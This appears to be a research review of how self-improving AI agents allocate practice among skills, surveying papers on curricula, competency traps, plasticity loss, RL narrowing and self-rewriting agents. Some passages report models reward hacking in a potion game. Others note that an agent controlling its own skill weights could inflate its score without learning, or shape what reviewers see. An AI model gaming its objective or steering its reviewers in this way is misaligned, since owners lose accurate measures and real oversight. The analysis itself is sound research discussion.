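Molinaro and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking, meaning that the models collected positive feedback by exploiting a known solution. The term seems a little harsh, because the instructions did not ask for anything else. The experiment is better evidence of what models do when the objective is vague than of how well they could pursue a clear one. In the earlier experiment with cartoon monsters, telling people to prepare for a test changed which activities they chose, and a similar instruction might change a model's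 choices too.

A second game in the same paper did have a clear objective. Players had to fill as many fishing nets as possible, each with one kind of animal. The number of animals on offer kept changing, and switching to another kind emptied the net. People tend to stay with one kind too long when another would fill the net faster. GPT-5 stayed even longer and filled 36.7 nets on average, compared with 38.6 for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Gemini filled 39.0, though it may have seen the published data from this game in training.

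Excessive persistence is therefore not just a response to vague instructions, although it cost GPT-5 only about two nets.

These models have all since been replaced, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort. Molinaro and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with medium reasoning effort on a website that matched the one the students used. It got 27% right while learning and 18% in the test, and chose two-ingredient potions 93% of the time. It often retried a potion with the same ingredients after they had failed. Some of this may reflect trouble using the website, and GPT-5.4 is no longer current either.

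Newer models may well choose better. But anyone giving a model control of a budget should test its choices directly, because its success rate during practice can be misleading. GPT-5, for example, would have looked like the best learner in the potion game by that measure.

### An agent that decides when to stop

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, gave a language model a narrower choice and much more guidance. Their agent improves stored routines, in this case packages of instructions and scripts. It may write up to four revised versions of each routine. In each round, it does the following:

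1. **Review.** It reads the record of earlier revisions and their results.
2. **Diagnose.** It runs the current version and works out why it failed.
3. **Revise.** It writes one or two new versions. For each, it states what should improve and what result would show that the idea was wrong.
4. **Test.** It measures how well the new versions do.
5. **Check.** It sends each version to a separate reviewer, which sees the evidence but not the agent's private reasoning and can reject the version.
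6. **Decide.** It picks the version to build on next, or stops.

The agent can compare different ideas by writing two versions at once, but writing one leaves more of the budget for following up on the result. The agent is supposed to stop when the diagnosis reveals little left to fix. It can also keep a version whose score has not risen if the record shows progress on the failure that version was meant to fix. That could help with a skill like C, which improves slowly at first.

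The agent's own instructions are also a routine, and it can revise them in the same way. In one case, it noticed that it had chosen a revision that tied with the previous version and still failed for the same reason. It added a rule to check tied revisions for progress on the targeted failure. On the problems used for this test, the average gain from improving a routine rose from 0.55 to 0.83. With the final instructions, the agent chose 54% of tied revisions, down from 83% with the original ones.

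Tao and colleagues tested the routines on 83 tasks, using the model GPT-6 Luna:

| Source of the routine | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No routine | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent just before the task | 42.9% |
| SkillEvolver, which follows a fixed procedure | 54.5% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ with its revised instructions | 60.7% |

Skill∞ used about 8% more input tokens per routine than SkillEvolver. Revising its instructions took extra compute once, roughly as much as improving eleven routines.

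The revised instructions added 4.8 points, but the experiment does not show how much the agent's decisions about how to use its budget contributed, because Tao and colleagues did not compare them with a fixed schedule, such as always writing all four versions. The gain could come from better diagnosis or from the reviewer. On some tasks where the method had already helped, raising the limit from one version to eight increased the pass rate from 47.5% to 82.5%. The agent can therefore use a larger budget, but this result does not show whether it stops at the right time.

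The limit also applies to each routine separately. If the agent stops early on an easy routine, it saves computing time but can't use the leftover attempts on a harder one. The agent with five skills, however, has to decide when to shift effort from one skill to another.

### Planning by the iterations left

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, which relies on a fixed, human-designed step to suggest what to change in its code. A hyperagent can rewrite both the part of itself that does tasks and the part that makes improvements. The improving part starts with access to the code, past results and the number of iterations left. Its only instruction is to change any part of the code.

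The agents added tools for tracking performance and a memory of what had worked. Without being asked, one agent also wrote a rule for planning around the remaining iterations. With more than five left, it would consider fundamental changes, such as a new way of reasoning. With three to five, it would refine what it had, and with two or fewer, it would make only safe changes and fix serious bugs.

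Planning around the remaining time makes sense, as skill C showed, but the details of the rule look arbitrary. In a run of 100 iterations, the rule's advice would change only near the end. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the rule helped.

They did test the whole system on two kinds of task. In one, the agent predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated robot. The table shows median scores over five runs:

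| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improving part | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did much better when it could change the part of itself that makes improvements, but its lead over the version that people had customised was not statistically significant. The gain on paper decisions looks larger than it is because the starting agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. On programming, the original Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7% and hyperagents reached 26.7%, though the hyperagents started from a lower score.

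### Which version to develop next

An agent that rewrites itself builds up many versions, and it has to choose which one to develop further. The Darwin Gödel Machine tends to choose versions that score well and have few direct descendants. Hyperagents use a similar rule, in which the chance of choosing version $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

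Here $\alpha_i$ is the version's score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores so far, and $n_i$ is the number of working versions made directly from it. Suppose $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is 0.5 and two versions score 0.6 and 0.4. If neither has descendants, the better version is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the weaker one. If the better version has nine direct descendants and the weaker one has none, the weaker one is 3.7 times as likely to be chosen.

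The rule gives weaker versions a chance because a version's score measures how well it does its tasks, not how well its descendants will do. In one experiment with hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues took agents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Both these agents and a fresh agent scored zero at first. After 50 iterations, the best descendants of the transferred agents had a median score of 0.630, while those of the fresh agent were still at zero. Transferring only the part that makes improvements gave 0.620, so nearly all the benefit came from an ability that the initial score had not measured.

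The best agents also often descended from versions that scored lower than earlier ones. When the researchers removed the archive of old versions, performance fell to 0.0 on papers and 0.116 on robots. But without the archive, the system always built on its latest version, even if that version was worse, so the comparison doesn't show that keeping an archive is better than always building on the best version.

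The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to measure a version's potential more directly. It pools the test results of a version and all its descendants, together called a clade. Suppose version X passes 30 of 50 tests and its descendants pass 40 of 100, while version Y passes 20 of 50 and its descendants pass 60 of 100. X scores higher than Y, but Y's clade passes 80 of 150 tests and X's clade passes 70. The method would therefore tend to develop Y, though it uses Thompson sampling, so it still sometimes chooses versions whose potential is uncertain.

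This estimate has limits too. A new version has no descendants, so its own score is the only evidence about it. The average can also be low when one descendant is excellent and the rest are poor, even though the agent mainly needs one excellent descendant.

Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents write their own rule for choosing versions, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents soon reinvented a standard bandit method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. Some added softmax choice and ways to detect when progress had stalled. The average score over both tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the rule that people had written. With only five runs of each, none of these differences was statistically significant. The agents' rules used suitable methods, but the researchers suspect that they were too complicated and too sensitive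 to their settings.

### Letting a formula choose

In *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes research plans, carries them out and suggests variations based on the results, but a formula determines which plan the system attempts next. Planning and carrying out the plans share one budget of tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes.

Let $Q$ be the average result of a plan and its variations, leaving out those the system has dropped for doing badly. The chance of choosing a tested branch is proportional to $Q^{\alpha}$, where

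$$\alpha = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{r},\,10\right)$$

and $r$ is the share of the budget that remains. For untested plans, the formula uses the parent plan's results and the model's own estimate of how promising the variation is.

Suppose one branch averages 0.6 and another 0.4. With the full budget left, the better branch has a 60% chance of being chosen. This rises to 69% with half the budget left, 88% with a fifth and 98% with a tenth. The system explores early, when it can still act on what it learns, and then concentrates on what has worked.

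The researchers compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, which keeps editing a single line of work and reverses changes that don't help. Both systems used GPT-5 and had the same token budget. On 12 tasks that involved rediscovering known findings about AI, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 with 13 attempts per task, and AutoResearch averaged 0.702 with 27. More than half of that difference came from one task. On eight programming tasks, PrimeScientist averaged 0.482 and AutoResearch 0.443, but the whole difference came from one task.

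These results come from one run of each system per task. In a repeat with a smaller model and three runs on each of six programming tasks, both systems scored 0.436, but PrimeScientist made 24% fewer attempts. Its clearest benefit is therefore needing fewer experiments. This would save money when experiments are expensive, but both systems had the same token budget.

Yu and colleagues also varied the formula alone. Over eight tasks, their formula averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always taking the best branch, 0.551 for a standard tree-search rule, and 0.546 for random choice. Their formula matched or beat the tree-search rule on every task.

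With the smaller model, the formula that adjusts $\alpha$ to the remaining budget averaged 0.537, against 0.502 for a fixed $\alpha = 0$, 0.452 for $\alpha = 3$ and 0.507 for $\alpha = 10$. Oddly, the middle value did worse than both extremes, but with only two or three runs of each formula, much of this pattern could be chance. The results only weakly favour adjusting to the remaining budget.

### Do agents need to control their own learning?

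Liu and van der Schaar argue that agents will keep improving only if they take over more of these decisions. They call this intrinsic metacognitive learning, as opposed to the extrinsic kind, in which people design the learning loop and the agent follows it.

They expect fixed loops to fail when the agent moves to a new kind of task or outgrows the loop. For example, a loop that depends on knowing the right answers may be useless for a skill where nobody has an answer key. And if an agent improves faster at solving problems than at checking answers, a loop in which it grades itself will gradually stop helping.

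The Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates the first problem. Its loop was built for programming and failed on tasks involving papers and robots, while hyperagents adapted without any custom work. After people rewrote one step of the loop, its results no longer differed from the hyperagents' by a statistically significant amount. This suggests that a fixed loop can work in a new domain but needs human effort each time, which could become a serious bottleneck for an agent with thousands of skills.

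J-Zero gives some evidence of the second problem, since its model kept improving for longer when the judge trained too. But people designed the procedure for training the judge, and a fixed procedure can adapt if one of its parts learns.

Another problem with the argument is that a fixed rule need not be inflexible. A formula based on learning progress stays the same, but the choices it produces change with the agent's results. PrimeScientist's formula responds to both results and the remaining budget. Such rules should stay useful longer than a list of exercises written in advance, though they can still measure the wrong thing.

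The claim about long-term improvement remains untested. Hyperagents and Skill∞ both kept the underlying language model unchanged, so neither experiment shows what happens when a model becomes much more capable than its loop was designed for. The agents in Hyperagents could rewrite their own improvement process, but their progress still levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest the fixed set of tasks may be why.

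Liu and van der Schaar don't recommend giving agents complete control. They warn that an agent could get trapped in a loop where it learns nothing useful, which is close to what most of the models did in the potion game. They suggest that people could set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or that people could hand over decisions gradually as the agent proves reliable.

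For the five-skill agent, a cautious approach would let the language model diagnose failures and propose exercises, while a tested formula divides the hours. The Craftax method similarly used a language model to predict which goals would help with others. The model could also propose its own division each month, and people could try both divisions on separate copies of the agent. If the model's divisions reliably led to better results on unseen tests, that would be a good reason to let it replace the formula.

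## How does an agent become locked into a narrow set of skills, and what prevents it?

An agent is locked into a narrow set of skills only if its past choices keep it there when a wider spread of effort would do more for its objective. Spending nearly all its time on two skills may be the best use of its budget. For example, an agent that neglects writing has specialised sensibly if its users need only mathematics and code repair, but not if they also need writing.

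Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, called this problem a competency trap. A firm gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and becomes better at it. It never gets enough practice with a superior procedure to make it worth using. They write that specialisation is still an advantage when the firm practises the procedure with the most potential. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, give the example of Ford, which kept cutting the cost of making the Model T and then had to close its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A.

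### How an early lead grows

Suppose an agent succeeds at 30% of programming tasks and 3% of theorem-proving tasks, and the two skills are equally important. Suppose also that an hour of practice raises a success rate $p$ by $2p(1-p)$ percentage points, so that learning is fastest at 50% and slow near 0% and 100%. An hour of programming then adds 0.42 points, about seven times as much as the 0.06 points from an hour of theorem proving.

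If the agent divides its time in proportion to these gains, it spends 88% of its hours on programming, seven times as many as on theorem proving. Programming also improves seven times as much per hour, so overall it improves about fifty times as fast.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the budget. The table compares three ways of dividing it, assuming that the proportional rule keeps adjusting as the success rates change:

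| Budget | Division of time | Programming | Theorem proving | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | In proportion to expected gain | 71% | 4% | 75 |
| 100 hours | Even | 54% | 8% | 62 |
| 100 hours | Best: all on programming | 76% | 3% | 79 |
| 300 hours | In proportion to expected gain | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| 300 hours | Even | 90% | 38% | 128 |
| 300 hours | Best: 84 on programming, 216 on theorem proving | 70% | 70% | 140 |

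With 100 hours, the agent is right to concentrate on programming, but with 300 hours, the proportional rule does worse than an even split and 25 points worse than the best plan.

The lead fades once programming levels off. After about 216 hours, programming has reached 93% and theorem proving 7%, and from then on theorem proving gets more of the time. With 1,000 hours, the same rule would bring both skills above 99%.

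The imbalance doesn't fade if the leading skill never levels off. An agent can keep its programming success rate at 50% indefinitely by setting itself harder problems as it improves, or by inventing variations on the same problems. Programming then starts with 90% of the hours and never becomes less attractive. The agent would need about 580 hours in total to bring theorem proving from 3% to 30%, compared with about 130 if it practised nothing else. If theorem proving had started at exactly 0%, the rule would never give it any time.

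### When one skill pushes another down

The calculation above assumes that practice on one skill does not affect the other. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when two skills compete for the same weights. In its smallest example, a learner faces two situations with the same two possible actions, and a different action is right in each. One of the learner's weights affects both situations, so a change that favours the right action in one favours the wrong action in the other.

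Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the learner's chances of choosing correctly in the two situations. Under a standard form of reinforcement learning, with equal practice in both, the first changes at the rate

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2\,[J_1(1-J_1)]^2 - J_1(1-J_1)\,J_2(1-J_2),$$

and the second follows the same formula with the numbers swapped. The squared term is what the learner gains from its own successes in that situation, and the other term is the damage from learning in the other situation. At 30% and 3%, the rates are about +0.082 and −0.004, so the weaker skill gets worse although it receives just as much practice.

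The weaker skill starts to recover only when the stronger one is almost fully learned. By then the weaker skill has declined further and produces even fewer successes to learn from, so overall performance stays flat for a long time. Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference. In larger versions of the problem, with eight situations, the learner typically learned the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the last. They warn that choosing tasks by recent learning progress makes the effect stronger.

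These plateaus occur only when skills interfere with each other and poor performance slows learning. When Schaul and colleagues showed the learner the right action instead of waiting for it to succeed, the interference remained but the plateaus disappeared. Mixing in 10% random actions also weakens the link between performance and learning, because even an incompetent learner then succeeds occasionally. Training separate networks removes the interference, but it takes more resources, and the networks have to be combined later. Schaul and colleagues also point out that many large reinforcement learning systems show no such plateaus.

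Researchers later looked for the effect in realistic systems. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) describes an agent that quickly reached 6,600 points in a game and then stopped improving. When the researchers started a new agent of the same design from the position where the first was stuck, the new agent got further. They concluded that interference, rather than a failure to explore, was holding the first agent back. The new agent may also have done better because its fresh network learned more easily than one that had already trained for a long time.

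*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on 256 mathematics problems that it almost never solved, either alone or mixed with 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The mixture helped at first, but the model then levelled off and ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when trained on them alone. Adding problems that it solved 60% of the time made the result even worse.

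Easier goals did help the agent reach harder ones in the Craftax experiments, but those goals were steps towards the harder ones, as collecting 32 pieces of wood is a step towards collecting 64. The easy problems in *POPE* were not chosen for this purpose. In a test that paired one hard problem with one easy one, the easy problem did less harm when it was closely related to the hard one, but the model still learned the hard problem fastest without any easy problem. An agent should therefore not assume that general practice will eventually make a very hard skill learnable.

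Qu and colleagues address this by showing the model the opening lines of a correct solution and letting it finish the problem itself. The model then sometimes succeeds, and what it learns carries over to the same problems without the hint. With 16 attempts at each problem, a model trained this way solved 10% more of the hard problems than one given standard training. The main drawback is that a person or a stronger system must supply the solutions.

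### Skills that are hard to score

A skill can also lose its practice because the agent can't see it improving. Suppose a judge marks each text the agent writes as acceptable or not, and is right with probability $q$ whatever the text's true quality. If the true success rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$(1-q) + (2q-1)\,p.$$

If a judge is right 80% of the time, a real gain of 10 points shows up as 6. If it is right 50% of the time, the gain doesn't show up at all, and an agent that follows learning progress will stop practising. This could explain the zero gain for writing in the first month of the running example. Gains in mathematics and code repair show up in full because those skills have answer keys and test suites.

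Levinthal and March saw the same bias in firms. Work on existing products brings clearer and faster feedback than work on new ones, so firms that learn well from feedback tend to work less and less on new products.

The agent can partly correct for an unreliable judge. If people carefully grade a sample of texts, the agent can estimate $q$ and divide the measured gain by $2q-1$. Dividing also magnifies the noise, so a judge that is right 80% of the time requires nearly three times as many test attempts for the same precision. The correction is useless when the judge is close to guessing. Someone then has to set the skill's share of the budget by hand or pay for better grading. Grading 200 texts at five minutes each would take a person about 17 hours.

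### When returning to a skill becomes harder

An agent that neglects a skill may forget it, and may also lose some of its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This loss makes lock-in worse because new skills become harder to learn the longer the agent waits.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on thousands of short tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. Although the tasks did not get harder, by the 2,000th the networks did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

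The same problem appeared in a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Even when its surroundings stayed the same, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. Most of the units in its network had become almost inactive. Two changes largely prevented the decline: a small penalty on large weights, and continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values.

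The evidence for language models is weaker so far. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, repeatedly trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. All the models eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, but the effect was small and appeared later in larger models. Doubling a model's size delayed it by a factor of about 1.8. If this trend holds well beyond the sizes they tested, a model with 1 billion parameters would show the effect after about 1.8 trillion tokens of training, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion.

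Changing the agent's practice gradually may also help. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found much less loss of plasticity when they blended each task into the next instead of switching abruptly. Their experiments used small image and artificial text tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues got a partly similar result with their 27-million-parameter model. After 320 billion tokens of training on one language at a time, the model was worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test. Mixing all eight languages together delayed this decline to 475 billion tokens but didn't prevent it.

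Changing the mixture gradually needs no extra computing time but makes the agent slower to respond. Other remedies change the model itself. *FIRE* (2026) surveys methods that partly reset the weights or keep them near their starting values, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can restore some of the lost ability. An agent that tries these would need to retest its existing skills, since any large change to the weights could damage those skills.

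### Does reinforcement learning make a model narrower?

Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, but it may also make other correct approaches rarer. Suppose an agent solves a problem with an unusual method once in every 100 attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 47% chance of finding that solution at least once. If training makes the method ten times rarer, the chance drops to 6%, and the agent will seldom have a success with that method to learn from.

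Researchers study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem with success rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large $k$ shows what the model can do with many tries.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made the main case that training narrows a model. It found that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and that the range of problems the models could solve often shrank as training went on. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a more recent example, in a 14-billion-parameter model. Training raised the model's accuracy on one try by 2.1 points, but the share of problems it solved within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

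Other studies found no narrowing. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), trained models generally kept their advantage with up to 10 tries. That fits *What Broke & Why*, where the trained model was also ahead at 4 and 16 tries and fell behind only at 64. But in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Bangera and Gupta gave a 1-billion-parameter model up to 256 tries at school mathematics, and training raised its success rate from 94.5% to 96.9%. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers.) They think the model only got better at using what it knew, because its internal representation of reasoning mistakes did not become clearer, but that would not make it narrower.

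The model's earlier training may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mostly sharpened existing abilities in a model already trained on worked solutions to the same questions. Without that earlier training, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to succeed both on a single try and within 32 tries.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer the best reconciliation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems 20 times, with eight attempts at each problem. The share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of the eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the 5th and 20th passes, its accuracy on two hard tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the share of test problems it solved at least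 once in 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During the same training, the model learned to solve some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. A drop in the total number of problems it can solve therefore doesn't prove that it learned nothing new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems lost in training separately, which would show an agent how much ability it had lost through practice.

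Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept more variety and saved three quarters of the training time. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also tried updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. On difficult tests, the resulting model solved more problems within 256 tries than the original model did. Training on these failures works in their setup because every wrong answer is penalized, whereas under GRPO a group of attempts that all fail has no effect.

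Other methods reward unusual solutions, as in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), or combine the weights of several copies of a model, as in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that simple fixes, such as stopping training early or making answers more random, often reduce accuracy on a single try, which is what most users care about. Its method improved both single-try accuracy and diversity on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

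An agent can also keep a broad set of skills through long training if the training tasks are varied. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was trained at length in several fields at once and improved in all of them, by 14% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 55% in logic puzzles. All of these experiments used fairly small models, so the balance between sharpening and discovery could differ in the largest ones.

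### Tools that favour one field

An agent's tools can lock it into a narrow set of skills even if its weights never change. Suppose it writes a program that reads test logs and cuts the time for a code repair attempt from six minutes to three. It can then make twice as many attempts in an hour, so its progress per hour may double. If the agent divides its time according to progress per hour, it will spend more time on code repair, and it may use that time to write more code repair tools.

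The Craftax experiments suggest that the effects of early choices last longer when an agent has a library of reusable skills. When all goals mattered equally, the language model's advice had a lasting benefit only for learners that could reuse earlier behaviour as subroutines. Without subroutines, about 94% of the goals learners achieved were the same with and without the advice. With subroutines, the effects of a bad early choice could probably last as long as those of a good one.

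Tools can also create a competency trap within a single skill. Say the agent answers 60% of research questions with its usual search tool and 40% with a new one. Each block of practice with the new tool adds 5 points, up to 90%. After one block, the new tool still looks much worse. The agent has to practise with it for more than four blocks before it does better with the new tool than with the usual one.

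Levitt and March argue that a firm is more likely to fall into the trap if it quickly changes its mind about which procedure to use, and less likely to if it quickly gets better at a new one. This suggests that an agent should slowly change how it divides its effort overall, but practice a new tool or skill enough in one stretch to give it a fair trial.

An agent that tries to avoid lock-in by constantly changing direction could fail to become competent at anything. Levinthal and March describe this pattern in firms as a failure trap, in which a firm drops each new idea because it disappoints at first, tries another, and never practises any of them long enough to succeed. They note that most new ideas are bad and that even good ones start poorly.

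### What it costs to stay broad

The simplest protection is a uniform share, which divides part of the budget evenly among all the skills, whatever their scores. With five skills and 950 hours of practice a month, a 20% share gives each skill 38 hours. But the version of the Craftax learner that used plain absolute progress spread its 20% over 256 goals, so each got less than 0.1%. Out of 950 hours, that would be about 45 minutes per goal, too little to learn anything difficult.

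The agent could instead pick five neglected goals each month and give each 38 hours. Covering all 256 would then take more than four years, so it would have to group related goals or estimate which ones it is ready to learn. If the 190 hours produced nothing, the agent would lose about 4.6 points a month at the first month's average rate.

A minimum share protects one important skill more directly, but it doesn't help if the agent lacks the prerequisites. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, the target goal got at least four of every 64 practice slots, or about 6%, but the method using plain absolute progress still made almost no headway on three of the four targets. Minimum shares can also use up the whole budget, as they would if each of 20 skills were guaranteed 5%.

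Absolute progress sends practice back to a skill that has declined, and it takes little extra work if the agent already has fresh test results. It doesn't help a skill that has never improved, and it can miss a slow decline. If writing gets worse by 1 point a month, even an 800-attempt test is too noisy to show the change from one month to the next. The same test can usually detect the 6-point loss over six months, but only if the agent compares its scores from the beginning and end of that period.

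These retention tests are worth running mainly on skills the agent has stopped practising, because practice already provides some evidence about the others. At the speeds assumed earlier, a test of 200 attempts takes 2.5 hours for mathematics and 33 hours for web research.

An agent can prevent forgetting through replay, which means mixing old tasks into new practice. Spending 10% of the budget on replay would take 95 hours a month, but the agent may not need it for every skill. Ding and Ye found that practising only the hardest Sudoku puzzles also kept a model good at the easier ones. Practising hard mathematics and programming problems helped much less with easier ones, so those skills needed replay. The agent can use a retention test to find out which case applies before it spends time on replay.

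Archives of earlier versions take little storage, but developing those versions in parallel takes a lot of compute, since each active version needs its own training and testing. An agent can use less compute by making a copy just to test whether it is locked in. It trains the copy on a neglected skill for a fixed time, as in the Vietnamese experiment. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used 5 billion tokens on each such test for every 40 billion tokens of ordinary training, or about an eighth extra.

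The five-skill agent could train one copy of itself on writing for 50 hours and a second copy on code repair for another 50, then compare the results. If the writing copy gains more on the weighted objective, including any effects on the other skills, the agent should move some of its time to writing. If it gains less, the agent may have specialised sensibly, or writing may, like skill C, need a longer trial before it produces gains.

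## Who should decide which capabilities matter?

An agent's test results show how quickly each skill improves, but not how much the improvement is worth to anyone. That depends on the weight the objective gives each skill. Every rule for dividing practice relies on some set of weights, even if nobody has written them down. A rule that follows learning progress, for instance, counts a point in mathematics as equal to a point in writing.

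Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how someone has divided up the list of skills. Suppose the person who wrote the five-skill list had entered code repair three times, once for each of three programming languages, and each entry gained the same 6 points in the first month. With equal weights, code repair would have three sevenths of the total weight instead of one fifth. A rule that divides hours in proportion to weighted gains would then give it 489 of the second month's 950 hours instead of 248, even though the agent is the same.

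An owner could also choose the weights deliberately. One option is to follow the share of user requests that need each skill, say 10% for mathematics, 50% for code repair, 20% for web research, 15% for writing and 5% for clarification. Another is to follow the cost of mistakes, which might give 5%, 20%, 30%, 5% and 40%. The table shows the hours that each choice produces from the same test results:

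| Skill | First month's gain | Equal, five entries | Equal, seven entries | By requests | By cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 83 | 54 | 43 | 14 |
| Code repair | 6 | 248 | 489 | 648 | 163 |
| Web research | 3 | 124 | 81 | 130 | 122 |
| Writing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clarification | 12 | 496 | 326 | 130 | 651 |

Both deliberate choices are reasonable, yet clarification gets five times as many hours under one as under the other. Writing gets no hours in any column because its measured gain was zero, so an owner who cares about it has to give it a minimum share as well as a weight.

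Research on self-improvement mostly does not address this choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of the field takes the objective as given. It records what a system changes and who checks the change, but not whether the system is still pursuing the right objective.

### Three ways to share the decision

In the most common arrangement, people set a weight for each capability, and the agent uses those weights to decide how many hours to spend on each. The weights reflect what people wanted when they set them, but they can go out of date. If users start sending scanned tables in March and the owner reviews the weights every three months, the agent could spend most of the spring practising for the old mix of requests.

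In a second arrangement, the agent proposes weights and people approve them. The agent might report that scanned tables caused a third of its recent research failures, and propose adding the reading of such tables as a sixth skill with a weight of 0.1. The owner can compare this with what users ask for. But waiting two days for reviewers to answer would nearly double the time needed to complete a 50-hour block of practice. Reviewers may also approve whatever they see, and the agent chooses what to show them. The owner could save reviewers' time by letting the agent shift a little weight between skills, perhaps 0.05 a month, without asking.

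In the third, the agent sets both the weights and the hours. The argument for this is that the agent has a record of every attempt and can notice a new kind of failure the same day, while people react slowly. Liu and van der Schaar object to fixed, human-designed learning loops, and their objection also counts against fixed weights, though they treat how to divide responsibility between people and agents as an open problem.

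The main argument against the third arrangement is that an agent can use what it knows about its own learning to work out which skills take little effort to improve, but not which ones matter. An agent that controls the weights can also raise its score without learning anything. After the first month, the five-skill agent's competences average 53% with equal weights. If it moves all the weight to writing, its score rises to 70% immediately. To prevent this, someone has to judge the weights by a standard that the agent can't change.

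### What happened when an agent chose its own direction

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, tested different amounts of freedom. They gave an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model ten rounds of up to three hours each to improve itself, by training its weights or rewriting its scaffold. In the open setting, it chose its own direction. In three others, people named a broad goal: reasoning, tool use or knowledge. All the instructions told it to preserve its other abilities. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved:

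| Setting | Science questions | Competition mathematics | Terminal tasks | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Open choice | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Tool use | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

Whether the agent chose well depends on how much weight each test gets. With equal weights on the four tests, letting the agent choose its own goal raised the average from 53.2 to 54.0, while giving it the tool-use goal raised it to 58.7. If factual questions get a weight of 0.7 and the other three tests 0.1 each, letting the agent choose lowers the score from 70.5 to 67.9, while the knowledge goal raises it to 74.1. An owner who mainly needed correct facts would have done better to set the knowledge goal than to let the agent choose.

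More precise instructions did not reliably help either. In another setting, people named the exact test and let the agent ask for its scores. The agent reached 18.0% on terminal tasks, better than with the broad goal, but fell to 65.6% on factual questions, far below its starting score.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that an agent is well placed to improve itself. When given broad goals, the agent did better than two stronger outside models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, at improving science scores for the reasoning goal, terminal scores for tool use and factual scores for knowledge. But it worked for 25 to 28 hours on each goal, while the outside models stopped within five hours.

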